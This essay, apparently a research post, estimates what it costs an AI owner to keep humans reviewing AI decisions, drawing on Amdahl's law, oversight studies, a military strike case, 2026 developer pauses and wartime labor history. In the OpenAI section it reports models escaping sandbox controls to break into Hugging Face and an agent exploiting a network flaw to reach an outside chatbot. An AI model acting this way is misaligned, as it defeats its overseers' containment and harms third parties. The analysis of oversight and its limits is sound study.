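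A plan can look excellent only because the score is wrong, so an owner who rejects baffling plans gives up less than it appears. This problem doesn't arise in Go, where the rules settle who won. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make AlphaGo's 37th move difficult or impossible to learn, and they don't recommend the method for today's systems. A growth maximizer is closer to the Go player's position than most owners are, because wealth is easier to measure than people's welfare. It can therefore trust its score more and has less to fear from plans it doesn't understand.

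### Teaching people to follow more

An owner can also try to raise p by having its AI teach people. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to do this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any human. The researchers searched its internal calculations for ideas that don't appear in human games, then collected positions that illustrate each idea. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

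In the 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, four top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to find AlphaZero's moves, studied its solutions and then tried again on new positions. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. With only four players, these gains are very uncertain, and some of them may have come from practice. But the grandmasters' comments suggest they understood AlphaZero's plans, even though they still missed about half of its moves.

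The grandmasters also saw only the most teachable ideas. Schut and colleagues first tested whether each idea could help another AI play better, and discarded the 97.6% that failed. Many of the discarded ideas were probably noise rather than deep insights that nobody could learn, so 2.4% isn't an estimate of p. But the result does suggest that finding something worth teaching takes a lot of work, even in a game where it's easy to tell whether a lesson helped.

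Teaching would also have to keep up with AI. Suppose people can never follow more than 10,000 plans, while the number AI considers grows from a million to 100 million. The owner's loss then grows from one standard deviation to nearly two in the normal case, and the share of the value it keeps falls from 5% to 0.2% in the Pareto case.

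## What does it cost to keep humans approving decisions as AI speeds up?

Even an easy-to-follow plan has to wait until someone reads it. As AI gets faster and human readers don't, the AI's owner loses more from the same review.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, one of them for human review, and AI speeds up only the other 99. If AI works ten times as fast as before, the job takes 10.9 hours, so it gets done about 9 times as fast. If AI works a thousand times as fast, the job takes 1.1 hours, which is about 91 times as fast. However good the AI becomes, the owner can't reach 100 times, because the hour of review remains. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why extra processors speed up a program only so far. If review takes a fraction r of the original time and AI does the rest s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

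1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

The table compares this owner with a growth maximizer that skips the review. The last column assumes that the two start with equal wealth, each job waits for the one before, and wealth grows in proportion to how fast jobs get done.

| Speed of AI | Time with review | Time without review | Speed given up | Owner's share after 8.5 e-foldings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 99 hours | 1% | 48% |
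| 10 | 10.9 hours | 9.9 hours | 9% | 31% |
| 100 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 50% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 66 minutes | 6 minutes | 91% | 0.04% |

The values tax starts at 1% and approaches 100% as AI improves and the owner moves down the table, whereas a constant tax would take the same percentage in every row. A growth maximizer would also keep any review that catches enough expensive mistakes to pay for itself, so only the review beyond that counts toward the tax.

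### When review doesn't hold up the work

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same law to chip design. If engineers spend 20% of a project writing candidate designs, AI that writes them 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast. But steps in real projects can overlap. AI can start on the next part while people check the last one, and the check adds no delay if they finish before anyone needs the result.

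Much of the economy is also slow for reasons unrelated to human review. Liang (2026) points out in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that a clinical trial takes years even if AI designs the drug in seconds. If industry would otherwise double every year, and approvals delay construction by a total of one week per doubling, the human-centered owner doubles its industry in 53 weeks instead of 52, a values tax of about 2%. The heavy losses in the table apply where thinking is the slow part and each step depends on the previous one, as in software or some kinds of trading.

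Overlapping jobs saves waiting time, but people still have to review the work. An owner can hire more reviewers, but the supply of people is limited. If every 100 hours' worth of work needs an hour of review, an economy that does 100 times as much work as today's would need as many hours of review as everyone now spends working. It would reach that size in fewer than seven doublings.

Liang's model gives a similar result. Better AI lowers the human effort per decision, but total effort stays proportional to the number of decisions. In one simulation, effort per decision fell from 1.05 units to 0.06 as the AI went from inferring none of what the person wanted to inferring 99% of it. Most of the remaining effort was checking. The model assumes that people must inspect a fixed share of the output, so it doesn't apply where a computer can do the checking, as with mathematical proofs.

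People could also check less often if the AI made fewer mistakes. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. If the owner wants at least an 80% chance of no errors between checks, people have to check every 22 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, they can check every 223 steps. An AI that is ten times as fast therefore needs about the same number of checks per hour if it also makes a tenth as many mistakes per step.

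### What people do when there is too much to approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible for programmers who can see the agent's work and undo it. But among businesses that build on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex ones, which are presumably harder to watch.

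Software teams also face longer queues. Programmers normally submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before merging it into the product. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, report that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026. They also cite figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking developers' work. When organizations used AI most, the median pull request spent 5.4 times as long in review as when they used it least, and 31% more pull requests were merged without review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes earlier Faros figures, which showed a 91% increase in review time at teams that relied heavily on AI.

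In public projects on GitHub, by contrast, agents' pull requests were merged faster than people's in every month studied, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). They were also less likely to be reviewed, though that gap was narrowing. Some may have been reviewed in a conversation with an agent, which Treude and Baltes note leaves no trace on the pull request.

Other projects keep human review by restricting which changes they accept, and so give up whatever the excluded changes would have added. The web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers, and the programming language Rust accepts AI-written changes only under strict conditions. Treude and Baltes found that projects reported adopting restrictions like these more often than any other response.

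### Does the reviewer improve the decision?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. The teams did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and teams tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. An owner who lets people overrule a superior AI may therefore get worse decisions as well as slower ones. But the experiments measured performance, and an owner may want people to decide even when their decisions are slightly worse.

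People can also avoid spoiling good decisions by approving everything, but then their review delays the owner without adding any control. Doctors seem to come close to this with computer warnings about drug prescriptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings, often because they were irrelevant.

Better AI can make human reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. In a visual search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice on job applications, and those with the better AI judged the applications less accurately because they were less attentive. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors alert rises as AI becomes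 more accurate.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with AI output when it was easier to verify or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. It also warns that nearly all the evidence on oversight predates agents that work on long tasks by themselves.

### Rationing attention

Checking a random sample of decisions after the fact doesn't delay them, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions. If 300 randomly chosen decisions are all fine, the owner can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad, whether there are a million decisions or a billion. But a billion decisions could still include nearly ten million bad ones. Sampling after the fact also can't prevent a disaster, and someone who checks one decision in a thousand will probably never see the one that caused it.

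An owner can instead ask people to approve only high-stakes decisions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people reviewed only those, and each took no longer to review than the average action, the hour of review in the 100-hour job would shrink to 29 seconds. With AI a thousand times as fast, the owner would work at 93% of its rival's speed instead of 9%. But if AI became another 125 times faster, the owner would be back at 9%. At this speed, an AI would also have to decide which decisions are important enough for people to review. It could miss small decisions that add up, such as a thousand modest rent increases that together empty a neighborhood.

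Approving a policy takes the same time however often the AI applies it. A landlord could tell its AI never to raise anyone's rent by more than 3% a year, then let it manage a million homes. But the owner gives up judgment about cases that nobody foresaw when they wrote the policy. Policies also go out of date. If AI packs a year's worth of change into a week, people will have to reconsider them weekly instead of yearly.

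Other AIs could do the reviewing, which would remove the limit on speed. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that if a person is accountable for the result, somebody has to verify the AI reviewer's work as well, and the chain has to end with a human whose time is limited. This problem seems manageable, because the human could check a small sample of verdicts. But an AI reviewer that is a copy of the AI it reviews may make the same mistakes. Harmful approvals may also increase if volume grows faster than screening improves. In the paper's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half.

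### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combined information from sources such as radar, drones and satellites. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and suggested how, as the Pentagon's AI chief explained in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

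One of the first day's strikes hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings, but *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes what officials told Bloomberg. A military database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had separated the school from the neighboring base since about 2017. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that didn't connect to the main targeting database. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it isn't clear why. Work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours, which left less time for extra confirmation.

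Palantir said there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It later added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence. Retired general David Petraeus said he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If so, human approval did not prevent the strike.

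Many people can check different targets at the same time, so a rate of one target every 86 seconds doesn't rule out careful review. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so ten minutes might have been enough to find the mistake. Ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets is 167 hours of work. The Defense Department's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% to fewer than 20 people, which implies they once had nearly 200. That many people could have checked the whole list in an hour, at least for targets that planners had chosen in advance. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

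Speed also achieved less than its advocates hoped. The list of targets was reportedly almost exhausted by July, but the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. In Amdahl's terms, finding targets wasn't the slow part of winning the war. Speed may still have mattered on the first day, before commanders and weapons could move.

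Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Checking them would require records of what the AI did, but a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm (*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, 2026).

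### Could an owner stop checking altogether?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, the researcher Tom Davidson doubted that competition would force people to give up their wealth to AI. He could let his own AIs earn as much as possible "with 0 oversight or need to check in with me". If that works, the owner loses no earnings to human approval, but only because he no longer approves the AIs' decisions.

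An owner who stops checking an AI's decisions has to be confident beforehand that the AI, and every new AI it builds or hires, will keep serving the owner for as long as the growth lasts. The owner also has to be confident that the AI will protect the money and hand back control when asked. That is enough for an owner who only wants to spend the proceeds on people later. An owner with scruples also has to be confident that the AI knows which profitable deals the owner would refuse, including kinds of deals that didn't exist when the AI started.

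An owner who cares only about average wealth might stop checking long before the AI was that reliable. If wealth doubles every year without review, and review slows growth by 9%, dropping review raises expected wealth unless it adds more than about a 6% chance each year of losing everything. A 6% annual risk gives the owner almost an even chance of ruin within ten years. If review slows growth by 91%, the break-even risk is 47% a year. A growth maximizer might accept these risks, but people who depend on the owner for food and shelter would have good reason to object.

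Davidson's argument depends on AI being aligned and truthful. He thinks leaders with such AI would hear about dangers in time to agree on a response. He also thinks refusing to hand decisions to it could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. But he warns that people might come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down risks, and that those who still wanted the truth might become a shrinking minority.

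Some owners also want people to be in charge for its own sake, so an AI that makes every decision correctly without human approval still gives them less of what they want. They could postpone being in charge, much as Shulman's Eudaimonians postpone creating happy lives. In Davidson's worst case, leaders do this by waiting in a bunker, or as software, while their AIs compete, and then taking control of the resources. Everyone else would have to live with whatever the AIs decided in the meantime.

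## What have AI developers paid for holding back?

In 2026 several AI developers halted training, removed data or refused a customer's terms, citing safety or principle. Their losses are some of the few real figures for what restraint costs an AI developer. Some of these losses are alignment taxes rather than values taxes, because a growth maximizer also needs AI that obeys. It too would stop training a model that kept breaking out of its test environment.

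### Anthropic's six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Rojas (2026) writes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to work such as alignment.

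*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic leads its closest rival by three months, six weeks is half its lead. If wealth doubled every year, an owner that fell six weeks behind in everything would lose about 8% of its wealth relative to a rival.

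The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, gives a much smaller estimate. Its median is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low.

Both figures can be right, because Anthropic delayed a training run but not its research. Its staff can keep inventing better methods, testing them on small models and improving existing models, and the January run can use whatever they learn by then. Existing AI also keeps helping them. METR, which measures what AI can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that Anthropic progresses about 1.7 times as fast with AI as it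 would without it.

Suppose the next model would raise that from 1.7 to 1.8 times. If it arrives 42 days late, Anthropic does 42 days of research at the lower speed, and can make up the difference in 42 × 0.1/1.8 days, or about 2.3. (This is an illustration, not the Project's own calculation.) If the next model instead doubled the current speed of research, making up for the same delay would take 21 days.

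Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. If the company keeps this up, it should have a larger effect than the six-week delay, because the wait repeats with every new model. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The table shows how far such waits would push back three milestones if developers applied them throughout. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the AI Futures Project's model.

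| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Even the longer wait gains only a few months, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. Häggström (2026) called the 14-day promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it" in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

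These estimates concern when dangerous AI arrives, not what Anthropic loses. Its main loss is probably the revenue that a better model would have earned six weeks sooner. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). One morning's price may reflect other things, but it gives no sign that investors expected the delay to be expensive.

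The delay may also have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent this time on later stages of training anyway. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because events leave it no choice.

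Recruitment may offset some of the disadvantage of holding back. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If they adopt it, they face the same constraint, and Anthropic is no longer at a disadvantage.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had less choice about slowing down. In July, during a cybersecurity test, its models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest category of hacking ability in its safety rules. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, in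 which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest model for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run.

The second pause began on September 20. An AI agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, while it looked for the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. OpenAI described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarized in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

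OpenAI also delayed releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The company expects to need more pauses as the technology develops (NTB, *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*).

A pause in training leaves expensive chips idle unless the company has other work for them. OpenAI had other work. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If OpenAI used the idle chips to serve customers, it recovered part of the cost of the pause.

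Most of that cost was an alignment tax, because a growth maximizer whose AI broke into other companies' systems would also want to regain control of it, if only to avoid lawsuits and protect its own secrets. A growth maximizer might have resumed training sooner, and only the extra days the developer waited count as a values tax.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much ground to Anthropic. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI about as much as the delay had slowed Anthropic. The two companies have also started to discuss slowing down together. Siddiqui reports that before the September halt, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rivals. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on how capable their models may become before safety research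 catches up. He suggested basing these limits partly on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, but noted that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

### Moonshot's missing data

To limit misuse, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23. The model did worse on a hacking test as a result.

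Leaving out the material comes closer to a sacrifice made purely for values, since the model would have obeyed Moonshot just as well with the material left in. A growth maximizer would have kept it, unless it feared lawsuits or a ban. The loss also lasts longer than the loss from a pause, because Moonshot has to leave the material out of every new model to keep to its principle.

Moonshot probably lost some customers who wanted help testing their own security. The benefit to everyone else may be small, because attackers can use other models or, if they have the right data and skills, train the missing knowledge back into Moonshot's.

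### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a developer paying for a side constraint. In July 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each won a defense contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

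On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. This threatened Anthropic's sales to defense contractors as well as to the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

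Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the label, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a similar label that the Pentagon had issued under a different law. Anthropic could therefore sell to other agencies but not to the Pentagon while the two cases continued.

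Even the full $200 million contract was only about 1.4% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was running at about $14 billion in February. But Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A company that turns down a customer usually loses only that customer's business, but a government can frighten away other customers too.

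Anthropic's revenue kept growing anyway, and by early April it had passed a rate of $30 billion a year, more than double the February figure. The dispute may have attracted some users, since Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store within days of the ban. But Anthropic could still have lost a lot of revenue, since nobody knows how much it would have earned without the dispute.

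Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from getting AI, but it may have affected the terms. Altman admitted that OpenAI's deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added explicit wording against surveillance of Americans.

### Promises that depended on rivals

Developers have also withdrawn promises that they thought would put them at too great a disadvantage. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, during the dispute with the Pentagon, it replaced that promise with one to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

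OpenAI had added a similar exception to its safety rules in April 2025. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Two months earlier Google had dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Its executives pointed to a "global competition taking place for AI leadership".

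These reasons are convenient for the companies, but they may also be sincere. The commenter who compared the two companies' delays imagined a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. If it stopped alone, it would make a good outcome less likely by its own estimate. But several developers can each believe they are the careful one, and they might then all keep going even if each would prefer that everyone slowed down.

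Anthropic still delayed its next model nine months after weakening its promise, so companies may accept restraint more readily when they can choose how long it lasts. They can't choose that if they promise to stop until safety measures catch up. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

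### From weeks to decades

These cases show that a rich company can lose several weeks and stay near the front. Over decades, the outcome depends on how often such losses recur. An owner that lost six weeks every year in everything it did would have a values tax of about 12%. If it started with half of all wealth, its share would fall to 27% over the 8.5 e-foldings of growth that Earth's sunlight allows. If it lost only two or three days a year, because its other work continued during the delay, its share would still be about 49%.

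A pause of the same length also loses more progress as research speeds up. If METR is right that Anthropic now moves twice as fast as it used to, stopping all research for two weeks loses as much progress as stopping for four weeks once did.

The rivals in these cases were not growth maximizers either. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the same autumn, and both answer to courts, employees and customers who might object to recklessness. A rival that never paused would have gained more from their delays.

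A six-week delay is also easier to accept when a developer has a comfortable lead. If American developers are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, they could take four to eight such delays before losing their lead, assuming each delay sets back all their progress and their rivals never pause.

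## What happens to costly protections in total war?

The AI developers who held back in 2026 risked some revenue and part of their lead. A country in a total war commits most of its economy and people to the fighting, and if defeated it can lose its independence and millions of lives. The two world wars therefore show which protections governments keep when even a small disadvantage might ruin them.

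### Britain puts its workers under orders

Parliament passed the Defence of the Realm Act on August 8, 1914, four days after Britain entered the First World War. The act let ministers write their own regulations for the country's safety. They used it to censor letters and newspapers, take over arms factories and shorten pub opening hours. The government also suspended limits on working hours in munitions plants and let women work there at night. The Munitions of War Act of 1915 banned strikes in the industry and stopped workers from changing employers without their current employer's permission, though employers could still fire them. The government dropped the permission rule in October 1917. Most of its wartime powers lapsed in August 1921, when the war officially ended.

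In the next war, Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in a single day, August 24, 1939. The act expressly ruled out forcing civilians into jobs, but that protection lasted only nine months. On May 22, 1940, two days after German troops reached the English Channel, Parliament let the government require people to put "their services and their property" at its disposal. The labor minister, Ernest Bevin, could order anyone in the country to do any work they were capable of. From March 1941, Essential Work Orders stopped people from leaving important jobs without permission. At their peak, the orders covered about 8¾ million people, roughly half of the civilian workforce, according to Hansard (1946), the record of Parliament's debates.

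Bevin used compulsion sparingly. By June 1945 his ministry had issued about 1.1 million directions to take particular jobs, but 70% went to men in building and civil engineering, and only 88,000 went to women. The Essential Work Orders also bound employers, who needed permission to dismiss anyone and had to guarantee a weekly wage and decent conditions. In a wartime survey of 2,683 women, published by MOI Digital, 46% approved of directing women into jobs, 27% approved with conditions and 14% were opposed.

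In 1940, the government also banned strikes unless the labor ministry had already had a chance to settle the dispute. Miners at Betteshanger in Kent struck anyway in January 1942, and the courts jailed three union officials and fined 1,085 men. After the strike entered its third week, the government started negotiating, and the miners got their minimum wage back. Britain needed the coal and had few other people who could dig it.

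### What the United States suspended

The United States could keep its protections at less risk because its factories were out of the enemy's reach, but it still weakened many of those protections.

| Protection | Wartime measure | Scale | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to strike | War Labor Disputes Act, June 1943, which let the president seize plants and made it a crime to encourage strikes in them | Dozens of seizures during the war | June 1947 |
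| Limits on hours | Executive Order 9301, February 1943, which set a minimum week of 48 hours where labor was short | Average factory week rose from 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944 | August 1945 |
| Limits on child labor | State waivers for longer hours and night work, and federal permission for girls of 16 and 17 to work on government contracts | Workers aged 14 to 17 rose from about 1 million in 1940 to nearly 3 million in 1944 | Mostly 1945 and 1946 |
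| Antitrust law | Agreement of March 1942 to postpone cases that might delay war production | Cases to which the military objected | 1945 |
| Liberty of Japanese Americans | Executive Order 9066, February 1942 | About 120,000 people, two-thirds of them citizens | Exclusion ended in January 1945, and the last camp closed in March 1946 |

Several of these protections survived in a weaker form. Employers could schedule long weeks but still had to pay time and a half beyond 40 hours. Congress extended the deadline for antitrust suits so prosecutors could bring the postponed cases later. Union leaders had promised not to strike, but the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* describes strikes at workplaces from aircraft plants to vegetable farms. As in Kent, coal miners had the most leverage, and they won extra pay in 1943 while the government was running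 the mines.

Japanese Americans lost far more than other Americans. The army removed them from the West Coast and held them in camps without charges or trials. A congressional commission concluded in the early 1980s that military necessity had not justified this, and blamed racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership. Hawaii was much closer to Japan, and more than a third of its people were of Japanese descent, but the authorities interned fewer than 2,000 of them. Hawaii's economy couldn't have run without the others. On the mainland, Japanese Americans were a tiny minority, and most voters lost nothing when the army removed them.

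### Did longer hours produce more shells?

By 1915, British munitions workers commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. The government appointed a committee to find out whether this was wise, and its investigators recorded hours and output in the factories. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reanalyzed their figures, including 122 weekly records for four groups of workers at one large plant. Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. After that, each extra hour added less than the one before, and beyond about 63 hours total output fell.

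The table follows from that curve if the value of an extra hour falls steadily from its full amount at 49 hours to zero at 63.

| Hours a week | Weekly output compared with 49 hours | Output per hour compared with 49 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 82% | 100% |
| 49 | 100% | 100% |
| 56 | 111% | 97% |
| 63 | 114% | 89% |
| 70 | 111% | 78% |

For the same number of hours, weeks that included Sunday work produced about 10% less than weeks with a day of rest. Pencavel estimates that people who worked 70 hours over seven days produced slightly less than people who worked 48 hours over six, so the extra 22 hours a week Britain took from those workers added nothing to output.

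These are small samples from one industry a century ago. They may also understate the harm, because the output figures exclude workers whom long hours had made too ill to work. Pencavel (2016) argues in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* that a long week also lowers output the next week if workers have too little time to recover.

A growth maximizer that needed human workers would therefore give them Sundays off and cap their week at about 63 hours. A rival with the same number of workers would produce about 12% less if it capped the week at 49 hours, and 29% less at 40. The first few hours of protection don't reduce output, but a modern working week would be a serious handicap in a war of production.

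Governments were slow to learn this. The committee recommended shorter hours in January 1916, and the Home Office ordered them that September. In 1940, after the Dunkirk evacuation, Britons again worked extremely long hours, until Bevin's ministry recommended limits.

### Forced labor in Germany

By the summer of 1944, nearly eight million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them against their will. They made up about a quarter of the workforce. Historians such as Ulrich Herbert and Mark Spoerer have collected wartime estimates of these workers' output, which vary widely by nationality, job and treatment. Civilians from occupied countries often produced between 60% and 100% as much as Germans, and concentration camp prisoners perhaps half as much or less. Firms that rented prisoners from the SS had a reason to report low output, so these figures are rough.

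Forced labor was useful to Germany despite its low productivity. If forced laborers made up a quarter of the workforce and each produced 70% as much as a German, they supplied about 19% of total output. Guards and food would reduce the gain, as would resistance, and the labor draft in France drove many young men to join the underground. Even so, a German government that refused to use forced labor would have had much less to fight with.

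Much of Nazi Germany's cruelty was wasteful even by the regime's own standards. By February 1942, Germany had let about two million captured Soviet soldiers die, mainly of hunger, disease and cold. That month a German labor official complained that only 1.1 million of 3.9 million prisoners were left to put to work. A growth maximizer would have fed the prisoners and kept them captive to work.

### Do democracies win more wars?

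Rights could also help a country fight. Soldiers may show more initiative for a government they chose, and leaders who can lose an election may avoid wars they expect to lose. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam examined wars between states since 1816. Democracies won 93% of the wars they started, while dictatorships won about 60%. When attacked, democracies won 63% of the time and dictatorships 34%. Reiter and Stam credited careful choice of wars and better performance on the battlefield. They found little sign that democracies won by outproducing their enemies.

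Alexander Downes objected in 2009 that this analysis left out wars that ended in a draw and counted countries that joined a war later as if they had been in it from the start. When he included draws and treated the late joiners separately, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Reiter and Stam defended their methods, and the dispute remains open, partly because there have been few wars between states and even fewer involving democracies.

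Choosing wars well doesn't help a country that is attacked, so the record of countries under attack matters more for an owner facing an aggressive growth maximizer. Those countries, however, had already suspended some rights, as Britain did when it postponed general elections in both world wars. The democracies also won the Second World War alongside the Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against the German army and had a 1940 decree that sent workers to prison for quitting their jobs.

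### What came back and what stayed

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that emergencies work like a ratchet, because governments take new powers in a crisis and give back only some of them afterwards. Officials and businesses come to depend on the new arrangements, courts accept them as precedents, and the public gets used to them.

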